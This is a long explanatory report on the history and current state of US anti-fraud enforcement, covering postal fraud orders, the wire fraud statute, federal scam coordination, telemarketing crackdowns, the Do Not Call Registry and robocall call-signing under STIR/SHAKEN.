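Critics objected that the department was judge in its own case. Its inspectors gathered the evidence, its lawyers brought the charges and its head decided. The healing school made this argument in its suit and added that the department could use the power to destroy any business that depended on the mail. Hoover complained that strangers would see the word "fraudulent" on letters nobody had opened. An order also blocked letters from people who had nothing to do with the scheme.

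Some people wanted a new right to contest fraud orders in a civil suit. The department's lawyers rejected the idea in a memorandum (Post Office Department, 1906). The healing school's case had shown that existing law already allowed a suit, but judges deferred to the department when the facts were in doubt.

Defenders of the orders mainly cited their speed. They also had a good answer to the complaint about private letters. The law forbade postmasters to open other people's mail, so they could not reliably tell a customer's payment from a personal letter and had to return everything or nothing. McPherson thought that orders would seldom, if ever, harm innocent people, and that the department would quickly correct its mistakes. That looks optimistic given the Lewis case, which was still before Congress years after the bank had closed.

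A mistaken order also did more damage than a correct one, because an honest business could lose the reputation and regular customers attached to its name, while a swindler lost a name he might have invented a month earlier.

### New names and addresses

Congress had foreseen some of this, and the 1890 law covered a swindler's agents as well as the swindler. If an advertisement told customers to send their registered letters or money orders to someone else, that person was presumed to be an agent unless they could show otherwise.

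This did not help against a new business with no visible link to the old one. The department acknowledged in 1917 that if it handled cases too slowly, swindlers could finish one profitable scheme and start again under another name and address. It said it decided cases faster each year as precedents built up. But Postmaster General Hitchcock had already come to prefer arrests because businesses reopened.

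An order did at least make a swindler start again with a new address, stationery and advertisements. To use invented numbers, if starting again cost $500 and the scheme made $100 a day, an order would take away only five days' profit, plus whatever was in the post. To stop the swindler altogether, the department would have had to find each new business before it recovered its starting costs, or put the swindler in prison.

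The U.S. Code's *Nonmailable Matter* chapter now has one section on mail addressed to a fictitious name or address and another on mail for people who do not live at the address given.

### The power today

By 1967 the Post Office was replacing the word "fraudulent" with "false representation", according to Linn's Stamp News. The change was substantive, because a statement can be false even if the person making it believes it.

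The modern fraud order comes from *39 USC 3005*, which lets the Postal Service act when it has satisfactory evidence that someone is running a lottery or using false representations to get money through the mail. It can have that person's mail returned to the senders and order the person to stop the scheme. In 1982 a House subcommittee held hearings on a bill to give the Postal Service inspection powers and to fine people who broke these orders (House Committee on Post Office and Civil Service, *Mail Fraud*, 1982). Civil penalties became available for conduct on or after 30 November 1983.

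Section 3007 of the same title covers the gap that McPherson found in 1907. A federal court can now order mail held while a case is pending if the Postal Service shows that it is likely to win, without having to prove that the defendant meant to deceive. Defendants may examine the held mail in front of a postal employee and must receive anything not clearly connected with the case, which protects private letters like those that Hoover and Kelly lost.

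The Postal Service rarely uses these powers. According to the *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) from its inspector general (USPS OIG), it filed three complaints in the six months to March 2026, one about a lottery and two about other schemes. All three ended in a consent agreement and a cease-and-desist order. The Postal Service issued no orders withholding mail, asked for no temporary restraining orders and imposed no civil penalties. The Postal Inspection Service's operating expenses over the same period were $332 million.

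In 1917 inspectors recommended or referred 172 cases in a year, about 29 times the current rate of complaints. The comparison is rough, partly because the Postal Service does not track how many businesses stop voluntarily, but those businesses probably don't account for so large a fall. More likely, the number fell because a swindler who takes payment by bank transfer or card loses little when the Post Office sends back the mail.

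## Why did wire fraud get a law but no agency of its own?

In 1952 Congress extended the mail fraud crime to the telephone, but it gave no agency the job that postal inspectors did for the mail. The new crime was one section of the Communications Act Amendments, a statute mostly about the FCC, and became section 1343 of the federal criminal code. Section 1343 names no agency to enforce it.

Congress probably saw no need to name an agency for wire fraud. The Post Office had taken on mail fraud because it carried the mail and already had investigators. Private companies ran the telephone network, so no government department was in the same position. By 1952 the Justice Department also had the FBI, founded in 1908, which could investigate a new federal crime without the government creating a new force.

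### The 1952 law and a call from Mexico

The drafters of the wire fraud law kept the mail fraud wording but required an interstate transmission of any "writings, signs, signals, pictures, or sounds" by "wire, radio or television communication" instead of a letter. The maximum penalty was the same as for mail fraud at the time, a $1,000 fine and five years in prison.

The law covered only interstate commerce, and a defendant in California soon got a charge dismissed on that ground. He was accused of making a fraudulent telephone call to Los Angeles, but he showed that he had called from Mexico, which made the call foreign commerce. The Justice Department then asked Congress to cover foreign calls too, in a letter printed in the House Judiciary Committee's *Fraud by Wire, Radio, or Television* (1956). The department also gave the example of stock promoters in Canada who telephoned Americans.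 The State Department and the FCC had no objection, and Congress made the change in July 1956.

American prosecutors could charge a caller in Canada, but a Canadian court might not hand him over. In 1940 the Supreme Court of Alberta refused to extradite a man for mail fraud. The treaty covered fraud, but the court did not recognise the American version as an offence in Canada (Williams, *Good Government by Prosecutorial Decree*). Wire fraud charges had the same weakness. Courts treated the mailing or the call as the essence of the crime, so some fugitives successfully argued that their charge was not really one of fraud (Rakoff, *The Federal Mail Fraud Statute (Part I)*, 1980).

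### What a prosecutor has to prove

To prove wire fraud, prosecutors must show that the defendant devised, or intended to devise, a scheme to defraud or to get money or property by false pretences. They must also show that the defendant sent a message across a state or national border, or caused someone else to send it, to carry out the scheme. The scheme requires an intent to deceive, which is harder to identify when an AI agent sends the messages.

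The message itself can be innocent. Courts read the mail and wire fraud laws in much the same way, and under the mail fraud law a defendant need not have planned to use the post if someone in his position could have foreseen its use. Each mailing is also a separate crime. By the same logic, a swindler who telephones one victim fifty times can face fifty counts, while one who cheats fifty people with a single broadcast may face one. Rakoff thought it odd that the number of charges depended on chance rather than harm.

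The amendment history kept by TRAC shows what Congress has changed since 1952:

| Year | Change to the wire fraud law |
|---|---|
| 1956 | Added foreign communications |
| 1989 | Up to $1 million and 20 years if the fraud affects a financial institution |
| 1990 | Raised those 20 years to 30 |
| 1994 | Replaced the $1,000 limit with the general scale of federal fines |
| 2002 | Raised the ordinary maximum from 5 years to 20 |
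| 2008 | Extended the $1 million and 30-year maximum to fraud involving disaster and emergency benefits |

Five of the six amendments raised penalties, and none added a technology to the law. Emails, fake trading websites and cryptocurrency transfers are all sent as signals by wire or radio, so the 1952 wording already covered them.

### Corruption cases

The broad wording also suited cases that had little to do with swindling strangers. Rakoff, who ran business fraud prosecutions at the federal prosecutor's office in Manhattan when he drafted his article, called the mail fraud law "our Stradivarius, our Colt 45, our Louisville Slugger, our Cuisinart". In the 1970s, prosecutors used the mail and wire fraud laws against Otto Kerner, a federal judge, and Marvin Mandel, a governor of Maryland. In such cases they often argued that a dishonest official had defrauded the public of good government.

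The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *McNally v. United States* (1987) and limited the crime to schemes that deprive someone of money or property. Congress responded in 1988 by adding schemes to deprive another person of "the intangible right of honest services", a phrase it did not define. Williams complained that this left prosecutors to decide what counted as good government. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Court confined the phrase to bribes and kickbacks. In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), it held that withholding information someone needs for a business decision is not enough for wire fraud.

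These rulings barely affect mass fraud cases, where the swindler is plainly after money. But corruption cases draw on the same prosecutors and are counted in the same statistics.

### Where a complaint goes

The FBI, the Secret Service (which investigates financial crime as well as protecting the president), postal inspectors and IRS criminal investigators all work on wire fraud. The 1952 law gave them a crime to charge, but it set up no office to receive complaints, no staff that would grow with the number of frauds, and nothing like the Post Office's fraud order.

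In 2000, the FBI started a complaint office that is now called the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). According to an FBI letter marking its 25th anniversary, IC3 was originally for law enforcement and became the main place for the public to report online crime. It received about 2,000 complaints a month in its early days and about 2,760 a day in 2025. The yearly total rose from 49,711 in 2001 to 1,008,597 in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026).

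IC3 analyses the complaints, publishes warnings about new scams and asks banks to freeze stolen payments. Many victims never report to IC3. According to the R Street Institute's *Fraud and Scams* (2026), local police often take a report, refer the victim to IC3 or the FTC, and file it as an isolated local case. A detective with no suspect nearby and no way to trace the money has no leads. The institute cites surveys in which about one victim in five told local police and 13% to 14% told a federal agency. Three-quarters of those who did not report the fraud assumed that reporting would not get their money back.

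Reporting to several agencies may not help either. A 71-year-old widower in Brentwood, California, lost his $1 million retirement account to a fake cryptocurrency investment. He contacted the FBI, the FTC and the Secret Service, but none could help.

### Complaints and prosecutions

Losses reported to IC3 rose 26% in 2025 to almost $20.9 billion, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026). Some complaints concerned extortion or data breaches. Online fraud accounted for about 453,000 complaints and more than $17.7 billion of the losses, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. IC3 lists investment fraud as the largest category, at $8.6 billion, followed by business email compromise, at $3 billion, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier and redirects a payment.

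TRAC counts 1,472 federal wire fraud prosecutions in the first six months of fiscal 2026, from October 2025 to March 2026. At that pace, the full year would have 2,944, or one for every 154 online fraud complaints and every $6 million or so in reported losses. The total may be lower, because prosecutions fell to 140 in March from an average of 266 a month over the previous five months.

The ratio is a rough guide at best, for reasons that pull in both directions:

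- One prosecution can cover a scheme with thousands of victims, which makes enforcement look weaker than it is.
- Prosecutors may charge an online fraud as money laundering or conspiracy instead, and states bring cases of their own.
- Many wire fraud cases have nothing to do with online scams. They may concern a bribed official or a false claim for disaster aid, which makes enforcement against scams look stronger than it is.
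- Most victims never complain, so the true number of frauds per prosecution is higher.

The years don't match either, since the complaints are for calendar 2025 and a prosecution can follow a complaint by several years.

Prosecutors usually win the cases that reach court. Williams found a conviction rate of almost 88% for mail fraud in the 1980s, and TRAC counts 1,380 wire fraud convictions in the same six months, though most of these must stem from earlier charges. The shortage is more likely of investigators and of suspects they can reach.

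### Thirteen agencies without a plan

In *Consumer Protection* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined who was working on scams. It interviewed 13 agencies that work to prevent, detect or respond to them. None knew of a government-wide strategy, and GAO found none. The government had no common definition of a scam and no estimate of total losses. GAO made 16 recommendations, including that the FBI lead the other agencies in writing a strategy.

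The FBI supported a strategy but objected to parts of the proposals for a common definition and estimate, according to Financial Planning's *Rising scam risk calls for coordinated prevention strategy, study says*. FedScoop (2026) reported that a GAO official told senators in January 2026 that the response from the FBI, the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had been "mixed". By then the FBI had outlined steps towards a strategy, but GAO still described the agencies as working largely independently.

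Without a common definition, agencies cannot easily add up their results. Democrats on Congress's Joint Economic Committee asked several of them how much money they had recovered from overseas scam compounds, and ABC News' *Cyberscams bilk Americans out of billions and few get money back* (2026) describes the answers. The FBI had returned $336 million to scam victims in 2025, about 2% of the online fraud losses reported to it that year. The Secret Service had returned more than $770 million over two fiscal years, but that figure covered fraud of all kinds. The State Department referred the committee to three other departments for details.

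The FTC told the committee it had returned $1.83 billion in fiscal 2025. But in its statement to Congress, it described about that amount as redress obtained and gave a much smaller figure for money returned.

### The Scam Center Strike Force

The Justice Department's largest joint effort is the Scam Center Strike Force, which the federal prosecutor's office in Washington, D.C., founded in 2025. Its partners include the FBI, the Secret Service, postal inspectors, tax investigators and the Drug Enforcement Administration (Justice Department, *Scam Center Strike Force*). The strike force has more than 150 staff, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The House Wants a Scam Task Force* (2026).

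The Strike Force covers one kind of fraud, cryptocurrency scams run from guarded compounds in Cambodia, Laos and Burma (Myanmar). It pursues the groups' leaders, freezes their cryptocurrency and tries to cut off the American internet and social media accounts they use. Among its first actions, it seized one Burmese compound's websites and sought warrants for the satellite terminals that connected another to the internet, according to the Justice Department's *New Scam Center Strike Force Battles Southeast Asian Crypto Investment Fraud*. During a 2026 "Disruption Week", companies voluntarily interrupted millions of accounts used by criminals in the region, according to the IRS's *Scam Center Strike Force announces results* (2026).

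By 24 November 2026 the Strike Force had restrained $1.08 billion in cryptocurrency, so its owners could not move it. That is about an eighth of the investment fraud losses reported to IC3 in 2025 alone, and the restrained money still has to go through the courts before victims can get it back.

On the same day, the Justice Department (2026) announced that since March its prosecutors had acted in over 400 cases against more than 800 defendants. Those actions include verdicts, sentences and extraditions as well as new charges, so the figures cannot be compared with TRAC's. The FBI added that its operation against scam centres had seized nearly $17 billion. That is about 16 times the Strike Force's total, but it is unclear from the announcement how much the two overlap.

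Raids on the compounds may also move the fraud elsewhere. *Scams in the US are at a record high* (Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz, 2026) traced $800,000 stolen from an American widower to a compound in Myanmar. Local authorities had since destroyed much of the compound, but many of the operations had moved and new sites had opened immediately. Similarly, swindlers used to reopen under a new name after a fraud order stopped their mail.

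### Who should lead?

The closest thing to a lead agency comes from Executive Order 14390, which President Trump signed on 6 March 2026. The order, published as the White House's *Combating Cybercrime, Fraud, and Predatory Schemes Against American Citizens* (2026), gave five cabinet members until 4 July to submit an action plan. The plan had to create a unit to coordinate federal work against foreign criminal groups that target Americans online. The unit would be inside the National Coordination Center, which was set up under a 2025 order on immigration enforcement. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Combats Cybercrime, Fraud, and Predatory Schemes* (2026) calls the center the "lead national element". The Strike Force is part of the center.

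The order does not cover a fraud run from Florida or give victims one place to complain. In October the Joint Economic Committee's Democrats were still asking Congress to require a government-wide strategy and create a single reporting site. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican, had made a similar complaint in September, six months after the order: "No agency has been told to own it" (quoted in FedScoop's *House advances bill putting ‘undermined’ FTC at center of scam-fighting efforts*, 2026).

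Several bills would choose a leader, but they disagree about which:

- Houchin's bill, which cleared a House subcommittee on 1 September, would have the FTC convene a task force with the Justice Department.
- Another House bill would put the State Department in charge of a task force on overseas compounds, with no new money.
- The TRAPS Act would create a Treasury-led task force on payment scams. It could only give advice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Wants a New Payment-Scam Task Force* (2026).
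- Senator Katie Britt's bill would set up a National Office for Scam and Fraud Prevention in the White House.

The office proposed in Britt's bill would coordinate federal agencies, states and companies, and write a "lexicon of fraud" so that agencies use the same terms. In November, Schoeff (2026) reported in *Britt bill would launch national office to combat financial fraud* that it was unclear whether the Senate would act before the end of the year.

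A coordinator would still depend on the agencies' own investigators. Representative Yvette Clarke, a Democrat, warned that Houchin's bill would fall short because the Trump administration had weakened the FTC. The TRAPS Act would cost about $1 million over five years. Britain has committed £250 million over three years to fighting fraud, while the US administration proposed cutting the FBI's budget by $555.1 million for fiscal 2026, according to The Cipher Brief's *New Presidential Executive Order Targets Transnational Cybercrime*.

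## What did telemarketing rules and the Do Not Call Registry achieve?

In the 1990s the FBI and the states ran large undercover operations against telephone sales fraud, and Congress passed the first federal laws written for telephone selling. In 2003 the FTC opened the National Do Not Call Registry, a list of numbers that most sellers may not call. The operations made large fraudulent call rooms rarer, and the registry sharply reduced sales calls from lawful companies. But fraudsters ignored the registry, and internet calling soon let them reach Americans from abroad with far fewer staff.

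### Inside a boiler room

Swindlers moved into telephone sales in the early 1980s, when cheap long-distance calls made legitimate telephone selling popular, according to a 1997 report by the Canada-United States Working Group on Telemarketing Fraud. Many callers "guaranteed" victims a valuable prize if they first paid a fee or bought overpriced vitamins. Others sold bogus investments or collected for invented charities.

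The larger frauds ran from "boiler rooms", offices full of salespeople on telephones. Edward Gould, a Las Vegas operator who had pleaded guilty to racketeering, wire fraud and money laundering, described the trade at a hearing published as the Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Telescams Exposed* (1996). New salespeople, called "fronters", phoned people who had never bought before. They could charge at most $900 and kept up to 35% of the sale. "Reloaders" phoned people who had already paid. They could charge any price and take home $5,000 to $15,000 a week.

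Gould's first company took in an average of $90,000 a week for seven months. His second averaged $70,000 a week for five months, and his third, the Consumer Protection Foundation, made more than $1.9 million in six months. Together they took in about $6 million in a year and a half. Part of this money came from "recovery" fraud, in which the caller offers to get back money that the victim lost to earlier callers. One Seattle woman who had lost $84,000 paid him $28,251 to recover it, and he spent the money on a hotel suite, clothes and nightclubs.

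Salespeople were probably the main expense. Kathryn Landreth, the chief federal prosecutor in Nevada, told the senators that an experienced salesperson could earn $50,000 to $90,000 a year, and that the telephone bills her office had seen came to thousands of dollars a month. A big operation also needed a room with many phone lines, lists of likely victims and a way to collect payments, and it often rented a mailbox to hide where the money went.

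Police could investigate a boiler room through its address, telephone records, customer lists and employees who knew how the business worked. "Rip and tear" operators were harder to catch because they called from motel rooms or phone booths and moved on once the money arrived.

Distance protected even the big telemarketing rooms from prosecution. Callers in Nevada avoided Nevadans, so their victims lived in other states, and they were often too frail or ashamed to testify. Nevada issued telemarketing companies a licence that Gould called "a license to steal". The state reviewed their scripts, but salespeople departed from them during calls.

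The government also could not cut off a swindler's telephone as easily as the Postmaster General could stop a swindler's mail. The Working Group found only one federal law that let a telephone company end service because a customer was using it for crime, and that law covered gambling. It recommended that both countries look for ways to deny service to fraudulent telemarketers, either by court or tribunal order or under a clause in the customer's contract.

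### Raids and recorded calls

The FBI had found ordinary investigation only marginally successful against telemarketing fraud, so in 1992 it began Operation Disconnect. Undercover agents visited boiler rooms posing as salesmen of a computer that would dial numbers automatically and play a recorded pitch. To write the pitch, the agents had to ask how the business worked, and the owners said they were in business to defraud people. The agents then staged a trial without recording the pitch or running the dialler. Other agents telephoned the boiler room, pretending to be eager customers.

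The arrests in March 1993 led other telemarketers to buy the raided companies' customer lists and call the victims, posing as FBI agents who could return their money for a fee.

Operation Senior Sentinel used victims' own telephones, a method that the Iowa attorney general's office had tried first. Its workings are described in the Justice Department's *Volunteer Retirees Go Undercover to Help Snare Dishonest Telemarketers* (1995):

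1. A victim, or the victim's family, let the FBI take over a telephone line that telemarketers were calling repeatedly.
2. Agents, retired agents or volunteers from AARP answered in the victim's place and recorded the calls. One agent of about 35 played an 83-year-old man.
3. The recordings went to a library in San Diego, paid for by the state attorneys general, where staff indexed them for investigators across the country.
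4. Prosecutors often brought charges where the victims lived instead of where the callers worked.

With the recordings, prosecutors no longer had to rely on an elderly victim's memory of a call, and they could use the caller's own words as evidence of an intent to deceive.

Operation Double Barrel continued to use this method on a larger scale. By its end, investigators had made more than 12,000 recordings, according to the Justice Department's *Press Conference* (1998).

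| Operation | Period | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect | 1992–1993 | About 240 arrests; 296 convictions by 1996; $7.6 million in assets seized |
| Senior Sentinel | 1993–1996 | 114 arrests before the main raids; 422 expected in the raids of December 1995 |
| Double Barrel | July 1996 to December 1998 | Nearly 800 people charged by federal prosecutors and nearly 200 by states; 400 sued |

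The number of Senior Sentinel arrests is uncertain. In 2000, the Las Vegas Sun reported almost 300 nationwide in the December raids, 138 of them in Las Vegas. A Nevada senator had told the 1996 hearing that there were more than 400, including more than 200 in Las Vegas. The FTC also sued five telemarketers in the sweep.

In 1998 a reporter asked officials whether they had caught a significant share of fraudulent telemarketers. Georgia's attorney general said his state was dealing with only a small portion of the problem. An FBI official believed the impact was significant but admitted that any number would be a guess.

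Loss estimates can't settle the question either. Officials put the annual cost at $40 billion in 1995, and the National Institute of Justice's *Telemarketing Predators* (2005) gave the same figure after a decade of raids. The figure may come from multiplication, since the Working Group put telephone sales in the two countries at over $400 billion and fraud at up to 10% of them. FTC chairman Robert Pitofsky gave senators a range of $3 billion to $40 billion, which is too wide to show a change.

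There is better evidence that the raids changed how the frauds operated. Landreth described "don't call" boards in boiler rooms that listed states for staff to avoid, such as Iowa and New Mexico, because prosecutors there were aggressive. This protected people in those states, but salespeople could still call people elsewhere. Some operators who escaped Operation Disconnect had moved to new states, where Senior Sentinel targeted them. After the 1995 raids, many operators switched from prize schemes to investment schemes involving wireless cable or ostrich farms.

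By 2005 large boiler rooms had become less common, mainly because they attracted the police, according to the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency. It interviewed 47 convicted telemarketers, who also described operations getting smaller and moving abroad. The threat of prison had not deterred them. But everyone interviewed had committed the crime and been caught, so the interviews could not show how many others the raids had deterred.

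Canada was one refuge for fraudulent telemarketers. In 2003 its anti-fraud centre estimated that 500 to 1,000 criminal boiler rooms were operating there on any given day and taking about $1 billion a year, according to the Binational Working Group on Cross-Border Mass-Marketing Fraud (2003). Extradition was slow and expensive, and one telemarketer told a prosecutor he would rather spend a million dollars fighting extradition than repay his victims.

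### The laws of 1991 and 1994

While the FBI pursued criminals, Congress regulated telephone selling as a business. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, aimed mainly at nuisance calls, restricted automatic diallers and recorded messages and told the FCC to write detailed rules. It also let people who received illegal calls sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate.

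The act allowed the FCC to create a national list of people who did not want sales calls. Instead, the FCC required each company to keep its own list, so people had to ask every caller separately to stop. That could stop calls from a department store, but it was little use against someone like Gould, who opened a new company every few months.

The Telemarketing and Consumer Fraud and Abuse Prevention Act of 1994 gave the FTC the job of policing deceptive telemarketing. The FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule, issued in 1995, required sellers to identify themselves, describe their goods accurately and explain that nobody had to pay to win a prize. It also banned calls before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m. and prohibited advance fees for promised loans.

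The rule made cases easier to prove because the FTC, unlike prosecutors in a wire fraud case, did not have to show intent to deceive. It could win by showing, for example, that a seller had demanded payment before handing over a prize.

The FCC and the FTC had overlapping but different powers. The FCC could regulate anyone who made calls, including banks and airlines, which are largely outside the FTC's authority. The FTC had more experience suing fraudsters, and its lawyers could ask a federal court to freeze a company's assets before the owners knew about the case.

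State attorneys general could also enforce the FTC's rule. By 1997, 45 states had their own telemarketing laws, but a state that shut down a caller under its own law could not easily stop that caller from phoning people in other states. The 1994 act let states seek a nationwide order in federal court.

### "Substantial assistance"

The Telemarketing Sales Rule also covers companies that help fraudulent sellers. A company breaks the rule if it gives "substantial assistance or support" to a telemarketer when it "knows or consciously avoids knowing" that the telemarketer is violating the rule's main provisions. The FTC therefore has to prove the telemarketer's violation as well as the company's substantial help and its knowledge or deliberate ignorance.

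The payment processor Universal Processing Services met all three conditions, according to the Eleventh Circuit's *Federal Trade Comm'r v. Universal Processing Services of Wisconsin, LLC* (2017). Its customer, a Florida business called Treasure Your Success, used automated calls to offer lower credit card interest rates. People who pressed 1 reached a salesperson, who charged them $600 to $1,000 for savings they never received. The scheme took more than $2.5 million.

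It could not have charged those cards without a processor. Universal's president personally approved the account because the agent who referred the scheme's two proprietors had brought in profitable customers for years, even though both proprietors had serious credit problems. He approved a second account even after an unusual number of cardholders disputed their charges and MasterCard identified the business as a possible fraud risk.

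The court held Universal jointly and severally liable for $1,734,972, the scheme's gains after refunds, so the FTC could collect the whole sum from Universal even though it was not a partner in the fraud. Universal argued that only members of a common enterprise could owe the full amount. The court disagreed, reasoning that the rule protects innocent companies because it requires a guilty state of mind.

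That protection also limits the rule. A processor that misses a fraud through ordinary carelessness may owe nothing, and companies have less reason to look for fraud if what they learn could make them liable. Deliberate ignorance is no defence, but the FTC has to prove that the ignorance was deliberate. In Universal's case, the FTC sued the scheme in October 2012, added the processor later and won the final appeal in December 2017.

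The court based the monetary award on section 13(b) of the FTC Act, a power that the Supreme Court narrowed in 2021. Because of that ruling, the FTC lost $550 million it had sought in a case over hidden fees, according to JD Supra's *FTC Wins Eleventh Circuit Ruling Over Hidden Fees and Deceptive Marketing*. The FTC can still seek refunds for violations of the telemarketing rule, because section 19 of the same act lets a court order them when a company breaks an FTC rule. The agency also still uses the assistance provision against processors, and a charge under it was among those that the payment company Nuvei settled in the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026).

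### The registry

At the 1996 Senate hearing, Peder Anderson, whose father-in-law had lost his savings to telephone and mail swindlers, proposed a national register of people who did not want unsolicited calls or letters. Sellers would have to check it before making contact and would face criminal penalties if they ignored it. The committee's chairman pointed out that many lonely older people looked forward to getting mail, whoever sent it. Anderson replied that his father-in-law would have signed up early on, before the swindlers had a hold on him.

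The FTC opened its registry on 27 June 2003. It covers only calls and is enforced mainly through civil penalties. People can list their numbers for free, online or by telephone. Sellers must download the numbers for the areas they call and remove them from their own lists. Political callers and some charities are exempt. More than 10 million numbers went on the registry in its first four days, and it had 258,515,050 active registrations on 30 September 2025, according to an FTC report quoted in Newswav's *Over 250 million spam numbers have been logged*.

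Sellers pay for the Do Not Call system, though only those who mean to obey the law have any reason to. Congress let the FTC collect up to $18.1 million in fees for the first year. The first five area codes are free, and in fiscal 2025 each additional one cost $80 a year, up to $22,038 for the whole country. The FTC raised the fees modestly for the year that began in October 2026, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Announces Increased Telemarketer Fees to Access the National Do Not Call* (2026).

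At first the registry sharply reduced sales calls. The 2009 *Economic Report of the President* cited a survey, taken less than a year after the registry began, in which registered people said their sales calls had fallen from an average of 30 a month to six. In a 2007 survey, 77% of registered people reported a large reduction. Both surveys relied on memory, but an 80% drop is too big to be mostly faulty recall. The drop also suggests that most of the calls had come from lawful companies, which had the most to lose from a lawsuit.

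The registry helped less against fraud. A sales call to a listed number is illegal unless an exemption applies, so the FTC can win a case without proving that anyone lied. The nineteenth-century lottery law helped postal inspectors in the same way. But a civil rule about whom to call is unlikely to deter a caller who already risks prison for wire fraud.

### The dialler becomes real

The machine that FBI agents had pretended to sell in 1992 soon became cheap to build. VoIP, which carries calls over the internet, lets a computer dial thousands of numbers at once, play a recording and display a false caller ID. The caller can be in any country with an internet connection, as long as a telephone company is willing to pass the calls into the American network.

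Recordings also cut the wage bill. For example, with invented numbers, if a salesperson dialling by hand makes 100 calls a day, a million calls would take 40 people a year of 250 working days. If a machine made the calls and one person in 200 pressed 1, only 5,000 conversations would remain, and one salesperson handling 20 a day could finish them in a year. Treasure Your Success used this method in 2011, though from Florida, where the FTC could find it.

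Since 2009 the FTC has banned most recorded sales calls unless the recipient has agreed in writing, whether or not the number is on the registry. The calls continued despite the ban, and in fiscal 2025 the FTC received more than 2.6 million Do Not Call complaints, mostly about robocalls. The most common subjects included debt reduction schemes and callers posing as officials, companies or relatives.

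The complaint figures were once much higher:

| Agency and year | Complaints |
|---|---|
| FTC, fiscal 2021 | about 5 million |
| FTC, fiscal 2024 | 2,085,133 |
| FTC, fiscal 2025 | over 2.6 million |
| FCC, 2018 | 333,146 |
| FCC, 2023 | 135,268 |
| FCC, 2024 | 159,804 |

(The FCC figures are from In Compliance Magazine's *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report* and count informal complaints.)

Robocall complaints to the FTC peaked in fiscal 2017. The agency credits the fall since then to several enforcement strategies, including the pursuit of VoIP companies that carry illegal calls, according to a report quoted in The Independent. Enforcement may well have helped, but telephone companies and apps also began to block suspicious calls, partly using numbers from the FTC's complaint data, and some people may have given up complaining. But complaints to the FTC rose by about a quarter in fiscal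 2025.

### A small agency

The FTC had about 1,700 employees in 1980, fewer than 1,000 in the early 1990s and about 1,100 for most of the 2010s. Far fewer people worked on telephone fraud, because those totals include the lawyers and economists who work on mergers. Divided among 1,100 people, the complaints of fiscal 2025 would come to more than 2,300 each.

The agency's output in the 1990s was correspondingly modest. Between 1993 and March 1996 it brought about 55 federal cases against fraudulent telemarketers. In the two years to July 1995 it returned more than $25 million to victims, about 0.4% of losses over that period even if they were only $3 billion a year, the bottom of Pitofsky's range.

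The FTC made up for some of this by working with others. Its lawyers served as temporary federal prosecutors on a task force in Chattanooga, Tennessee, and by 1996 more than 100 law enforcement organisations were using the complaint database it ran with the state attorneys general. In 2023 it announced Operation Stop Scam Calls, which it described as its largest crackdown on illegal telemarketing. Attorneys general from all 50 states joined the announcement, and the Justice Department counted about 90 cases of its own over roughly a year. The cases covered callers, whom raids increasingly could not reach, and companies that helped to place illegal calls.

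## Can telephone companies identify robocallers and shut them out?

Telephone companies can often trace a robocall to the company that first put it on the network, and the FCC can then order the others to refuse that company's calls. Robocalls continue because a new calling company costs little to set up, and because companies still cannot check the caller ID on many calls.

These methods rest mainly on the TRACED Act, a bipartisan law enacted on 30 December 2019. Congress told the FCC to make telephone companies sign calls digitally to vouch for the caller ID, under a system called STIR/SHAKEN. It also told the FCC to choose one industry group to run traceback, which means following a suspicious call back from company to company. To monitor compliance, the FCC set up the Robocall Mitigation Database, a public register that companies must stay on for others to accept their calls. The act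 also gave the FCC more time to penalise robocallers, though collecting the fines is a separate problem.

### Cheap calls and small companies

Fifty years ago a long-distance call within the United States cost 25 to 50 cents a minute, and companies rounded up to the next minute. Wholesale rates to American mobile phones are now below a cent a minute, and companies bill in six-second steps, according to the FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025). A million six-second calls cost $1,000 at a cent a minute, and would have cost at least $250,000 at the old prices. Unanswered calls are free, as Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robocalls*, a study of automated calls in 65 countries.

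The companies that pass calls between networks dislike very short calls, which use up capacity and earn little. Small VoIP companies specialise in them. Many have only a few staff, rented servers and a website where customers sign up. The FCC says that a disproportionate number of illegal calls start with VoIP companies, and that creating one is much easier than building a telephone network. A robocaller cut off by one VoIP company can therefore move to another or start their own.

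### How a call gets its signature

Suppose a clinic in Ohio phones a patient in Texas. If every company on the route uses internet technology and supports signing, the call goes through these steps:

1. The clinic's telephone company checks whether the clinic may use the number it wants to show.
2. The company writes a short record of the call, including how sure it is about the number, and signs the record with a certificate that identifies the company.
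3. It attaches the signed record to the message that sets up the call and hands both to the next company, often the one that charges least.
4. Each company on the route passes the record on.
5. The patient's company checks the signature. It can then show the call as verified on the patient's phone, or use the result to help decide whether to label the call as likely spam or block it.

The signing company chooses one of three levels of assurance, which Adei, Madathil and colleagues (2025) define in *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission*:

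| Level | What the signing company vouches for |
|---|---|
| A (full) | It knows the customer, and the customer has the right to use the number |
| B (partial) | It knows the customer but is unsure about the number |
| C (gateway) | Only the point where the call entered its network |

Even an A rating doesn't show that a caller is honest, because a swindler who rents a number in the ordinary way can qualify for one. Some callers now cycle through thousands of real numbers, using each only once or twice so that blocking software won't detect a pattern. *Prepared Testimony of Joshua M. Bercu*, a statement for a House hearing in June 2025, described this as a response to the new defences.

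### Where the signature gets lost

The clinic's call loses its signed record if any link on its route still uses pre-internet equipment, which cannot carry the record. Signatures also disappear on internet links, because companies commonly end a call at their own boundary and restart it for billing and routing. The United States has more than 7,300 telephone companies, and a single one that does not take part can remove the signature.

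Standards bodies approved a workaround in July 2021. Before a company sends a call over an old link, it posts the signed record to a database, and a company further along the route fetches it. Adoption is at an early stage. Adei and colleagues object that the design copies each record, unencrypted, to every such database in the country, so a breach of one would expose who calls whom. They built an encrypted alternative, Sidecar, whose prototype delays call connection by a fraction of a second.

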